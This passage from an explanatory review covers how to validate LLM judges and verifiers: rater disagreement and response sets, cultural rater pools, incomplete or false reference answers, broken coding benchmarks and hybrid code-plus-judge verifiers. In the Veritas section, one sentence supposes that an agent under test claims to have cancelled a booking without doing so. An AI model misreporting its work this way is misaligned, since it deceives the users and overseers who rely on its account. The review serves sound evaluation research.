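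Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the label more stable but doesn't correct the imbalance. Three raters drawn at random from the 80:20 pool would label the post offensive about 28% of the time. With 100 raters, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

A judge that passes the post is correct by the gold label, but it agrees with 80% of group A and only 5% of group B. On a test set with many such posts, a judge could score well by following group A's taste, and its overall agreement with people would not reveal this.

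A pool with equal numbers from each group isn't automatically the right standard either. If group B makes up 20% of the population, the 80:20 pool represents the population accurately, and most people don't find the post offensive. Better sampling can correct a pool that misrepresents the public, but people still have to decide whether a small group should lose every vote on posts that mainly concern its own members.

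### Forced choice and response sets

Majority voting also loses information because most rating tasks make each person choose a single answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this forced choice with response-set rating, where a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. For example, a rater who thinks a sarcastic comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic marks both. Under forced choice, the same rater has to pick one, and the data look as if the rater had rejected the other.

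Guerdan and colleagues describe how a forced-choice result comes about with a simple model:

O = F · E · θ

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each possible response set, such as "only toxic" or "both". E describes rater error, meaning the chance that someone reports a different set from the one they hold. F describes how people who find several answers reasonable choose between them, and O is the resulting share of raters who pick each answer. For a yes-or-no question without rater error, this becomes

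share choosing "toxic" = share who accept only "toxic" + f × share who accept both

where f is the probability that a rater who accepts both picks "toxic". Two constructed comments, with f at 0.5, show what the forced choice hides:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Choose "toxic" when forced | Include "toxic" in response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
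| Comment 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

The two comments have identical forced-choice results, but raters are divided over the first and mostly undecided about the second. The researchers prove that unless every rater finds exactly one answer reasonable, forced choices alone can't recover the response sets, no matter how many are collected and even if raters make no errors.

With response sets, the developer must choose a threshold, called τ (tau), for the share of raters who must accept a label before it applies. At a threshold of 50%, the second comment counts as toxic and the first doesn't. Under forced choice with a majority vote, neither counts as toxic.

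### Why the judge with the highest agreement can be a poor choice

Suppose people consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a large set of borderline comments, but answer "not toxic" when forced to choose, to give the writer the benefit of the doubt. One judge also rates both labels as reasonable, but answers "toxic" as a precaution when forced to choose. A second judge rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. The second judge matches people's forced choices every time, and the first never does. But the first judge matches people's view that both labels are reasonable, and it is the better choice for a developer who wants to remove whatever most people would accept as toxic.

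Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. In the published paper, the judges selected by forced-choice validation performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The figure was 30% in an earlier abstract, which was based on eight LLMs. In one example from the notes to the researchers' code, forced choice ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth.

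The comparison somewhat favours response sets, because the researchers also used them to define good performance. They tested how well a judge reproduces decisions such as removing a comment if more than half the raters would accept the label "toxic". A developer who wants each rater's single best answer could reasonably keep the forced-choice standard.

In an early draft of the paper, which judge came out best depended on how the human standard was defined. The researchers compared five judges on Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters had made forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge, matching the human standard on 61% of comments, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If 30% would, Mistral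 Small did better than Sonnet, at 84% to 55%. Ranking the judges by forced-choice agreement would have put Sonnet first under either assumption.

Mistral Small's scores look like those of a judge that calls nearly every comment toxic. As the assumed share rises, more comments count as toxic, so such a judge would be right more often without judging any better. Mistral Small scored 100% at an assumed share of 40%. The draft is therefore good evidence that rankings depend on how people resolve borderline cases, but weak evidence that Mistral Small was a good judge.

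Response sets need not take much more effort to collect. The notes to the code suggest that developers with an existing forced-choice dataset can get a reasonable estimate from about 100 paired ratings, in which people give both a forced choice and a response set. For a yes-or-no question, marking both answers may even be easier than struggling to pick one, though according to the notes, long lists of options may take raters more time. The notes also address the concern that raters will simply tick every option, on the grounds that forcing a choice hides their uncertainty without removing it.

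Response sets help most with ambiguous items and much less with principled disagreement. If everyone in group A who passed the offensive post thinks "not offensive" is the only reasonable answer, and everyone who objected thinks "offensive" is, the response sets contain the same information as the forced choices. The pooled share is still 35%, and it still depends on the mix of raters.

### More items or more raters?

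A developer with money for 1,000 ratings could get three ratings each for about 333 items, or 20 each for 50 items. With three ratings, the estimated share of people who find an item offensive can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Twenty ratings per item give a much better estimate but cover far fewer situations.

Researchers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested thousands of such splits, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They built a simulator from five datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. It generated ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, to show which splits reliably detected the difference.

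The best split depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority verdict, many items with a few raters each worked best, because extra raters seldom change which answer is the most common. Measures that compare the whole spread of answers needed fewer items and many more raters. One such measure is total variation:

TV = ½ × Σ |p_k − q_k|

where p_k and q_k are the shares of people and of model answers that fall on option k. Suppose 55% of people call one comment toxic and 95% call another toxic. The majority label is the same for both. If a model calls each comment toxic 95% of the time, its total variation is 0.40 on the first comment and 0 on the second, so only this measure registers that the model overstates the consensus on the first.

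The Decoder reports that about 1,000 ratings were often enough when they were split well between the number of items and the number of raters per item, while a poor split could give unreliable conclusions even with a much larger budget. Total variation needed the smallest budget of the measures tested. The article's headline advice of at least ten raters per item applies when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. The study recommends only a few raters per item for majority-vote accuracy.

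*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which used seven datasets, found that on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible comparisons than fewer ratings on more items. In simulations for the early draft of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues found that decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the full population on 30% of items. Using three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any change of agreement measure.

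The two budget studies compare models by their human ratings. Validating a judge is a similar problem, but the best way to split the budget might differ. The studies also don't establish who the raters should be. A hundred ratings per item from the 80:20 pool would estimate that pool's opinion very precisely, but wouldn't show whether it was the right pool to use.

### Six judges and two rater pools

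In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with two pools of people, one American and one from mainland China. Their benchmark has 626 AI-generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half of them American and half Chinese, each with a question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food is a typical subject. Americans tend to associate it with low quality, whereas in mainland China it is known as fresh and reliable.

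The American and Chinese pools had five raters each. Raters agreed well within each pool (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese), but the two pools' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12. Both pools recognised which culture an image came from, so they disagreed about its merits and not about what it showed. The researchers deliberately included many items that would divide the pools, so the correlation doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese disagree in general.

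Six judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, rated every image under ten prompts. The table shows their average error against each pool, in points on the five-point scale.

| Images | Error against American raters | Error against Chinese raters | Average difference between the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

Across all images, the judges were closer to the Chinese raters, with an error of 1.03 against 1.37 for the American raters. Much of this difference seems to come from leniency, as the judges gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6% to 16% of their ratings, depending on the model. Each pool rated images of its own culture more highly than the other pool did, so a lenient judge will be closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images and to the American raters on American ones, which is the pattern in the table.

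Lee and colleagues call the leniency a calibration failure. They argue that the judges also show an orientation failure, a default to one culture's norms, because a tilt towards the Chinese raters remained after two attempts to remove it. They measured the tilt on a scale from −1 (the Chinese consensus) to +1 (the American consensus).

The first attempt was a persona prompt telling the judge to answer as a typical American or a typical Chinese person. The American persona moved the judges in the right direction, but their average tilt on Chinese images was still −0.20. Only Llama 4 Scout ended up on the American side, at +0.13. On items that the American raters had scored 2 or lower, even the most effective American persona gave scores that low only 22% to 27% of the time. Most of the leniency therefore remained and could explain the rest of the tilt, so the evidence for a separate orientation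 failure is rather weak.

Relative to the distance between the two pools of raters, the judges were about equally poor at matching Americans on Chinese images and Chinese raters on American images. Averaged over the six judges, the errors were 69% and 72% of that distance. The researchers also point to an asymmetry, because with the best prompt for each purpose, the lowest error of any judge was 1.26 for Americans on Chinese images and 0.96 for Chinese raters on American images. However, the pools were further apart on the Chinese images. As a share of the distance between the pools, these errors are 58% and 70%, so the asymmetry reverses.

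The second attempt added five rated images to the prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5. This slightly worsened the tilt on Chinese images, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The judges gave more 5s but no more low scores. The results were nearly the same whether Americans or Chinese had rated the examples, and adding the examples to an American persona cancelled about half or more of the persona's effect. Perhaps five images are too few to show what a group dislikes, especially when both pools' examples cover the same five scores.

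A judge model's country of origin made little difference. On Chinese images, all six models' judgements were closer to those of the Chinese raters, and this tendency was only slightly weaker in the American-made models. A developer therefore can't assume that a locally made model will match local taste.

The two pools are themselves a narrow standard. All ten raters were between 24 and 30, came through university networks and knew both cultures well, so five older Americans from a small town might have disagreed with the American pool too. A check with 60 real photographs showed the same pattern more weakly. Every judge had to answer with a single digit, and only GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 ran in a reasoning mode, so the other four might do better with one.

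### One decision from several standards

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool of raters separately. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.50 with American ratings and 0.10 with Chinese ones is a poor judge for Chinese users, and an average of 0.30 would hide that. Separate figures also make it harder to dismiss a minority's consistent verdict as noise.

Reporting results separately for each group has practical limits. Researchers could divide people by age, region, religion or profession as well as by country, and each further division leaves fewer raters per group and less certain results. Groups also have their own minorities, such as the 20% of group A who found the post offensive. A moderation system must also either leave the post up or take it down, and several figures don't determine which it should do.

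Someone therefore has to choose a rule that turns the ratings into a decision. In the constructed example, a simple majority leaves the post up, because only 35% of the raters object. A 30% threshold removes it, and so does a rule that removes any post to which most members of any group object. A platform could also hide the post only from people in group B, but that would not help them much if the post insults them in front of everyone else.

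The ratings can't determine which rule is right. If the post is a slur against group B, there is a strong case for giving that group's objection extra weight. But the percentages could be the same for a photograph of two men holding hands, and a rule that lets any offended group remove a post would then work against the men in the picture. Distinguishing the two cases requires a moral judgement about whose objection deserves weight, and adding raters or improving the agreement measure can't replace that judgement.

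It also matters who chooses the standard. Clinicians may be entitled to set it for medical safety, and a school for its own chat. On a large platform, whoever hires the raters often makes the choice by default, and may not realise that the mix of raters decides some of the labels. If a named decision-maker publishes the rule, the people affected at least have someone to challenge. A single standard also has advantages, because users can predict it and it treats the same post the same way for everyone.

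Developers who store each rating with the rater's group can reach a single verdict without losing the disagreement. If they later change the rule for combining ratings, they can recalculate the gold labels and check whether a different judge now matches them better. They can't do this if they kept only the majority verdict. The records also matter when developers use human labels to correct a judge's totals, because the correction moves the totals towards the opinions of the people who supplied the labels.

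## How do incomplete or wrong reference answers distort the verdict?

Even when people agree on what a good answer is, the written reference can leave out acceptable answers, be false, or become outdated. A verifier that relies on the reference then repeats the mistake every time it grades that question.

### Incomplete, false and outdated references

One quiz question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference list gives only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, so a verifier that sticks to the list will reject "Melbourne", which is a strict error. Leaving an acceptable answer off the list can't make the verifier accept a wrong one. But if the reference leaves out something the question requires, the verifier can accept an incomplete answer. For example, when a question asks for both the source and the end of a river and the reference gives only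 the end, an answer that gives only the end will pass.

A wrong reference answer causes both strict and lenient errors. If the answer key for a physics problem lists 40 newtons instead of the correct 4, a verifier that follows the key rejects 4 and accepts 40.

Outdated references also cause both kinds of error, and the errors may depend on the model's age. For another quiz question, about the largest city in Ohio, the list of accepted answers still gives Cleveland, although Columbus is now larger. A model that learned from old text may answer "Cleveland" and pass, while a model with newer knowledge answers "Columbus" and fails, so the better-informed model looks worse.

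### How often reference matching rejects correct answers

The quiz and river examples come from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* by Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026). They had two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, answer factual questions from three public datasets. People then checked a held-out set of answers. Excluding refusals and two undecidable cases, 115 of these answers were correct and 26 were wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones.

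Incomplete references were only one cause of the 48 misses. Exact match also rejected paraphrases, and 11 of the 52 audited reference lists were partly wrong. Passing any answer that contains a reference cut the misses to 19 but also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers.

An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase of a reference answer, but it can't tell from the references alone that an acceptable answer is missing. On 624 labelled answers, a judge that saw only the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly where the references were incomplete. The researchers later sampled 998 answers from the EVOUNA benchmark. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong based on the benchmark's references were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled right were false. For short quiz answers, references that exclude right answers therefore seem to be a much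 bigger problem than references that let wrong ones through.

### How one-sided errors can reverse a choice

Developers often use a verifier to choose between alternatives, but its errors can affect some alternatives more than others. Feng and colleagues show how this can happen when the choice is between two ways of stating a model's confidence in the same answers.

A model can output a probability that its answer is right, but this confidence is often unreliable. Developers can adjust it with a formula fitted to earlier answers, then compare Brier scores to see whether the adjustment helps. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

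In the paper's example, the model gives a correct answer worded differently from the reference, so exact match labels it 0 although the true label is 1. The raw confidence is 1.00 and the adjusted confidence is 0.72.

| | Raw confidence (1.00) | Adjusted confidence (0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error with the true label, 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Squared error with the exact-match label, 0 | 1 | 0.52 |

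The wrong label turns a small advantage for the raw confidence into a large advantage for the adjusted one. Over a whole set of answers, grading errors shift the comparison between methods a and b by

Δ_s − Δ_Y = −2 × Σ w_i (p_ai − p_bi)(s_i − Y_i)

where Δ is the Brier score of method a minus that of method b, calculated either with the grader's scores (s) or with the human labels (Y). For each answer i, p_ai and p_bi are the two confidences and w_i is the answer's weight in the average. The formula follows from multiplying out the squares, because every term that doesn't contain both a confidence and a label cancels. In the example, the confidences differ by −0.28 and the grading error is −1, so this answer contributes −0.56, in favour of the adjusted confidence.

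Answers on which the two methods agree do not affect the comparison between them. Strict errors, which reject correct answers, and lenient errors, which accept wrong ones, can partly offset each other. But exact match made only strict errors, and each one favored the method that was less confident in that answer.

In the pilot, the methods chosen with exact-match labels scored 0.239 points better than the raw confidence on those labels, but 0.103 points worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) on human labels for the same answers. In a system that withholds any answer with a confidence below 80%, they would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. Part of this error arose before the methods were chosen, because the researchers had also fitted the adjustments to exact-match labels, so the adjusted confidences reflected a failure rate that included exact match's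 own mistakes.

The reversal was much weaker on 255 new questions. By the human labels, the chosen method was 0.017 points worse than the raw confidence (interval −0.031 to 0.060), so there may have been no real difference. Most of the pilot's reversal seems to come from matching words. In the pilot, the LLM judges, even those that saw only the references, led to the same choice of method as the human labels.

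The same reasoning suggests a risk when choosing between two models, though the paper doesn't test this. A model that happens to phrase its answers like the references could beat an equally accurate model that doesn't.

### A grader that looks beyond the references

Feng and colleagues designed a grader called FactForm to reduce strict errors. It first collects evidence. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question, and a second call condenses the results into a short factual note or reports that they don't settle the question. Neither step uses the answer under review, so the answer can't influence the search.

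The judge then fills in a form. It records whether the answer commits to a single candidate and how that candidate relates to the references. If there is no match, it records whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. It falls back on its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the references and the note is silent. A program converts the form into a score:

| What the judge records | Score |
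|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, with no choice between them | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Covers only part of the question, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note silent | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, if the judge believes the answer is correct, is unsure, or believes it is incorrect |

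If the answer contains a false statement about what the question asks, the program multiplies the score by 0.25, even when the answer matches a reference. The final score is 90% this value and 10% the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. In the Ohio case, "Columbus" matches no reference but the note supports it, so FactForm gave it 1.00, while a judge with only the references gave it 0.

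The researchers fixed the method and the criteria for success before testing FactForm against eight other graders on the 998 EVOUNA answers. People labelled 400 of these answers, marking 384 as correct or incorrect and the rest as refusals or undecidable. The graders were compared on balanced error, which is the average of strict error (the score that correct answers lose) and lenient error (the score that wrong answers gain). FactForm had a balanced error of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best alternative, an LLM judge that saw only the references and gave a yes-or-no verdict. FactForm had a lower strict error than this judge (0.082 against 0.198) but a higher lenient error (0.073 against 0.027).

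FactForm accepts wrong answers for at least two reasons. It normally gives full marks for matching a reference, so "Cleveland" would pass unless the judge flagged it as false. Its notes can also be misleading. In the note for a question about gales on the Beaufort wind scale, a gale covered forces 8 and 9, and FactForm accepted 9 when the right answer was 8.

About half of FactForm's advantage comes from the extra facts. Adding FactForm's note to the reference-only judge's prompt lowered that judge's balanced error from 0.112 to 0.095. The advantage also depends on the references and the judge model. On answers EVOUNA had marked correct, the reference-only judge did better than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the reference-based judges on the answers they all scored.

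It is also unclear whether FactForm leads to better choices. On the fresh answers, it selected the same confidence adjustment as most of the other graders, and that adjustment was slightly worse than the one that did best under the human labels. For short factual questions in English, the results support looking up facts when references may be incomplete, but they don't show that doing so prevents the reversals.

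### When the reference contradicts the judge's own knowledge

A false reference does the most damage if the judge follows it, and two studies seem to disagree about whether judges do. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones. Some replacements were random, such as Bing Russell for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible, such as Iceland consisting of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Thirteen judges graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The researchers counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference in the prompt, even a false one.

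The table shows how six of the judges handled random replacements on a set of general-knowledge questions. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in both columns.

| Judge | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning version) | 84% | 98% |
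| GPT-5 | 93% | 99% |

The judges' own knowledge seems to be the main cause of these failures. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement reference, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its accuracy loss from 37.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Each model marked them with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. Three people marked the same answers, and the table shows each model's average distance from the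 human mark, as a share of the marks available.

| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every model graded better with a correct reference solution than with none, and worse with a false one. On the 652 questions where human markers gave full marks, the models deducted an average of 29% to 60% of the marks when given false solutions. Yeadon and colleagues found five questions, each worth several marks, on which all five models gave zero to fully correct work. That count of questions seems low given the average deductions, so it may exclude the many one-mark questions.

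The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-3.5 wrote its physics answers without seeing the false solutions, so few of its answers would have matched them. The physics study therefore mainly tests whether a judge rejects a correct answer that contradicts a false reference. The judges in the other study usually rejected such answers too, and with random replacements on the general-knowledge questions, all 13 did so in about 65% of cases or more. For nine of them, the more common failure was rejecting a false answer that matched the reference, which the physics study hardly tests.

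When given a false reference, GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers and most of the false ones, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. By contrast, Qwen2.5 72B usually overrode the reference on a set of science questions with randomly replaced reference answers, rejecting the true answer only 23% of the time.

Differences in design may explain the rest. A physics solution with the wrong sign still looks plausible, whereas Bing Russell is an absurd answer to the question about Mowgli. Lee and colleagues found that, on the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 71% of the false answers that matched a plausible replacement and 27% of those that matched a random one.

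The physics questions also often require a calculation, while a judge may recall who Mowgli's enemy is. A judge that hasn't worked through the problem has little basis for rejecting the solution it is given. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its error with false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons before every answer, had a higher error of 0.391, so reasoning does not reliably prevent these mistakes.

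Newer models may also follow references more closely. GPT-5 almost always did, and the physics study used GPT-5.2 and others of similar age. Neither study varied plausibility, calculation and model age separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Both tendencies are risky when a developer can't be sure the references are correct. A judge that follows them closely reproduces their errors. GPT-5, for example, accepted 99% of the false answers that matched a random replacement for the reference. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may catch some false references, but it may also reject a correct one that contains a fact it hasn't learned. The second risk may be limited, because the judges were more likely to follow the reference on fast-changing facts.

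### Defects in technical benchmarks

Executable tests don't depend on wording, but they can still be faulty. Test writers often have a particular solution in mind, so their tests may require details that aren't in the task description.

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix problems from real software projects. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI noted that the benchmark's tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem, so they could reject correct solutions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix this.

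*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594) even if every other problem is sound. A model that wrote only correct code might therefore not score much above 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress could come from the tests.

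OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks come from real software projects and can be too strict, too vague or misleading. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names from the original code. This range may be lower because a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

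The audit of SWE-bench Verified probably provides little evidence about lenient errors, because it covered problems that models often fail. Models tend to pass tests that accept faulty code, so problems with such tests are unlikely to have been included.

### Tasks without a complete list of answers

None of these studies tested references for cultural or ethical questions, so applying their results there is an inference. Nobody could list every suitable letter of condolence or every defensible reply to a moral dilemma, so any set of references for such a task is incomplete. A judge that treats the set as the standard should therefore make more strict errors, rejecting acceptable answers, than it would on quiz questions, where a careful editor could list nearly every right answer.

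The physics study offers a little evidence that a single reference helps a judge to reject wrong answers but not to recognise the full range of right ones. When the five models received the correct solution, the number of wrong answers they all gave full marks fell from 13 to 2. The number of correct answers they all gave zero rose from 9 to 12, though an increase of three could be chance. These correct answers were typically rough estimates, explanations in unexpected words, or answers with small differences in rounding, such as 9.361 yards where the solution had 9.4.

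The strict errors would probably affect some answers more than others. If a reference letter of condolence follows one community's customs, the judge is more likely to reject letters that follow another's, and a model that writes like the author of the reference will seem more tactful than it is. An unrepresentative pool of raters can bias gold labels in a similar way, and a judge applying overly specific moral criteria can penalise a good argument for taking a different approach.

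FactForm's remedy is unlikely to help much here. It accepts an unlisted answer after finding a source that confirms it, but an encyclopedia can seldom confirm that a letter strikes the right tone. *JuICE* had a similar problem when it checked cultural claims against Wikipedia and often found no relevant entry.

Examples of marked work are no substitute for a complete list either. Yeadon and colleagues also had the models mark sets of short physics essays, some of them on the history and philosophy of physics. After the models were given five sets with their human marks, the average error of their combined mark fell from about 13 points out of 100 to about 3. But their ranking of the essays still had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.03). The models had apparently learned what marks people usually give, but not which essays people preferred. The human markers barely agreed on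 the ranking themselves (an average correlation of 0.05), so this isn't evidence that models are especially bad at judging essays. But a developer can't take a small average error as proof that the examples worked.

Cultural and ethical reference answers are also harder to prove false or outdated. A developer can settle the question about Ohio with population figures. But if the reference answer is a letter that addresses a widow by her late husband's name, some readers will consider it outdated and others correct, and a developer who rewrites it has to side with one group.

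## Which verifier designs handle these judgements better?

Looking up facts can compensate for an incomplete list of answers, and a prompt that describes kinds of cultural error helps a judge find more thick cultural errors. Neither helps much when a judge lets good formatting outweigh a serious breach, interprets a vague criterion in its own way, or makes the same mistakes as other models. Other designs target these failures, and their results suggest that how a developer splits a judgement into parts can matter as much as the choice of model.

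### Code for the facts, a model for the meaning

Suppose an AI agent writes a memo telling staff that a colleague is on sick leave. A program can compare the dates in the memo with the leave form, but it can't check whether the memo is considerate. An LLM judge can assess the tone but may miss a wrong date.

*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines code checks with an LLM judge. Its system generated 64,888 computer-based work tasks for training agents, each with its own verifier. To build a verifier, a model lists the task's requirements and gives each one a success condition, the evidence that would show it was met, a check and a weight. Code checks what it can from the files and the agent's log, such as spreadsheet totals. An LLM judge marks the rest against a rubric, including whether the content is accurate and complete.

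When the verifier serves as a training signal, the two scores combine as

reward = s^a × c^(1−a)

where s is the code score and c is the judge's score, both from 0 to 1, and a is the share of the weight that goes to code. Suppose the weights are equal and the memo passes every code check (s = 1), but the judge gives it only 0.25. The reward is 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.625. If either score is zero, so is the reward. Perfect formatting therefore makes up for less of the memo's tactlessness than it would in an average.

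Some requirements are red lines, and breaking one limits the maximum score. If the memo reveals the colleague's diagnosis and the cap is 0.3, it can't score more than 0.3, however good the rest is. In a weighted average, the same breach might cost only a few points. A cap suits ethical rules that merit elsewhere should not outweigh. (The 0.3 is invented, as the paper gives no values for the cap or the weights. Its instructions require only that correct content and safety count for more than the mere existence of a file.)

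The cap works only if the verifier detects the breach. A word search would find "cancer" in the memo but might miss "she starts on the oncology ward's treatment plan on Monday", which the LLM judge would then have to catch. The cap also makes false alarms more harmful, because a single one can limit the score of a good memo.

The evidence for this design is indirect. After training on the tasks, three models improved by an average of 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points on six agent benchmarks. Zou and colleagues did not compare the hybrid with another kind of verifier, so the gain could come from the tasks themselves. They tested the verifiers on correct and deliberately broken work, but say larger human audits are needed to establish how often the verifiers wrongly accept or reject an output.

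### Testing a verifier on known cases

A developer can estimate those error rates by giving the verifier attempts whose correct verdict is already known. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did this for several agent benchmarks. One was τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a bank. For each task, they made a set of attempts from the published solution:

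| Attempt | How it differs from the solution | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | No difference | Pass |
| Empty run | The agent does nothing | Fail |
| Near-miss | One step is missing, or one value is slightly off | Fail |
| Equivalent | Contains a harmless extra step, such as looking up a record | Pass |

The benchmark's official verifier judged every attempt correctly on only 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one near-miss, and it rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses on these tasks. On the remaining 24, the correct solution doesn't change the database, so an agent that did nothing passed the database check. Twenty-three of these tasks had no other check, so the agent got full marks.

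The single LLM judge that grades every task in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, had different faults. Zhang and colleagues audited 500 tasks. On 72 of them, the judge changed its verdict when given the same input again, and on 47 it rejected a correct paraphrase.

Developers often validate a new verifier by comparing it with official verdicts. If those verdicts are too lenient, a verifier that correctly rejects an attempt that narrowly fails will seem wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the defective cases they found before using the official verdicts as labels. They warn that some defects may remain, because they constructed most of the attempts themselves and real attempts may be harder to judge.

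They then used the remaining cases to test verifiers written by a coding agent. The coding agent's instructions list the evidence the verifier will see, and tell the agent to declare a requirement unchecked if none of that evidence can settle it. This rule would also be useful for context-dependent judgements. A judge that grades investment advice without knowing the client's debts could report that it can't assess suitability, instead of guessing. Another rule gives the database precedence when it conflicts with the conversation, since the agent being checked can claim to have cancelled a booking without doing so.

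On τ²-bench, these verifiers agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven coding agents without the extra instructions. Part of the gain came from a library of rules that the task descriptions leave out. Without the library, kappa fell to 0.47. However, the airline and banking rules came from other τ²-bench tasks and from the titles of its policy documents, so a developer without similar material may gain less.

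The extra rules helped only when combined with instructions to accept any correct result and keep each check as loose as possible. Without these instructions, the verifiers rejected more correct work, so kappa fell to 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the same agent with no additions. Even with the full set of instructions, the verifiers were still too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

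Developers could test a cultural or ethical judge in the same way. For example, they could take a story that Bangladeshi readers have approved, move a scene from a roadside tea stall to a coffee shop, and check whether the score falls. They could also change only the stall owner's name and check that the score stays the same. The test works only when readers agree that moving the scene makes the story worse, because otherwise there is no known verdict to test against.

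### Criteria written by experts

Expert rubrics address vague criteria by stating what an acceptable answer must contain. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them in CL-bench, which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, such as the laws of an invented country. Experts wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria, about 17 per task. One leaves a judge little room for interpretation because it requires the answer to give the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as $447 million net or $533 million gross, as stated in a source in the prompt.

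GPT-5.1 marked each solution against the criteria, and a solution counted as correct only if it met all of them. GPT-5.1's verdicts matched those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max more than 90% of the time, and annotators who reviewed its marking of 100 solutions found it more than 90% accurate. The annotators saw GPT-5.1's scores and explanations while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

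Whether 90% is a good result depends on whether it refers to whole solutions or single criteria. For whole solutions, it is fair but less impressive than it sounds. Models solved only about 17% of the tasks, so two verifiers that each passed 17% of the solutions at random would agree on about 72% of them. For single criteria, 90% is too low for an all-or-nothing score. A verifier that marked each of 17 criteria correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 17% of perfect solutions. At 99% per criterion, it would pass 84%. A long list of precise criteria can therefore make the final verdict too strict, even if the verifier marks most criteria correctly.

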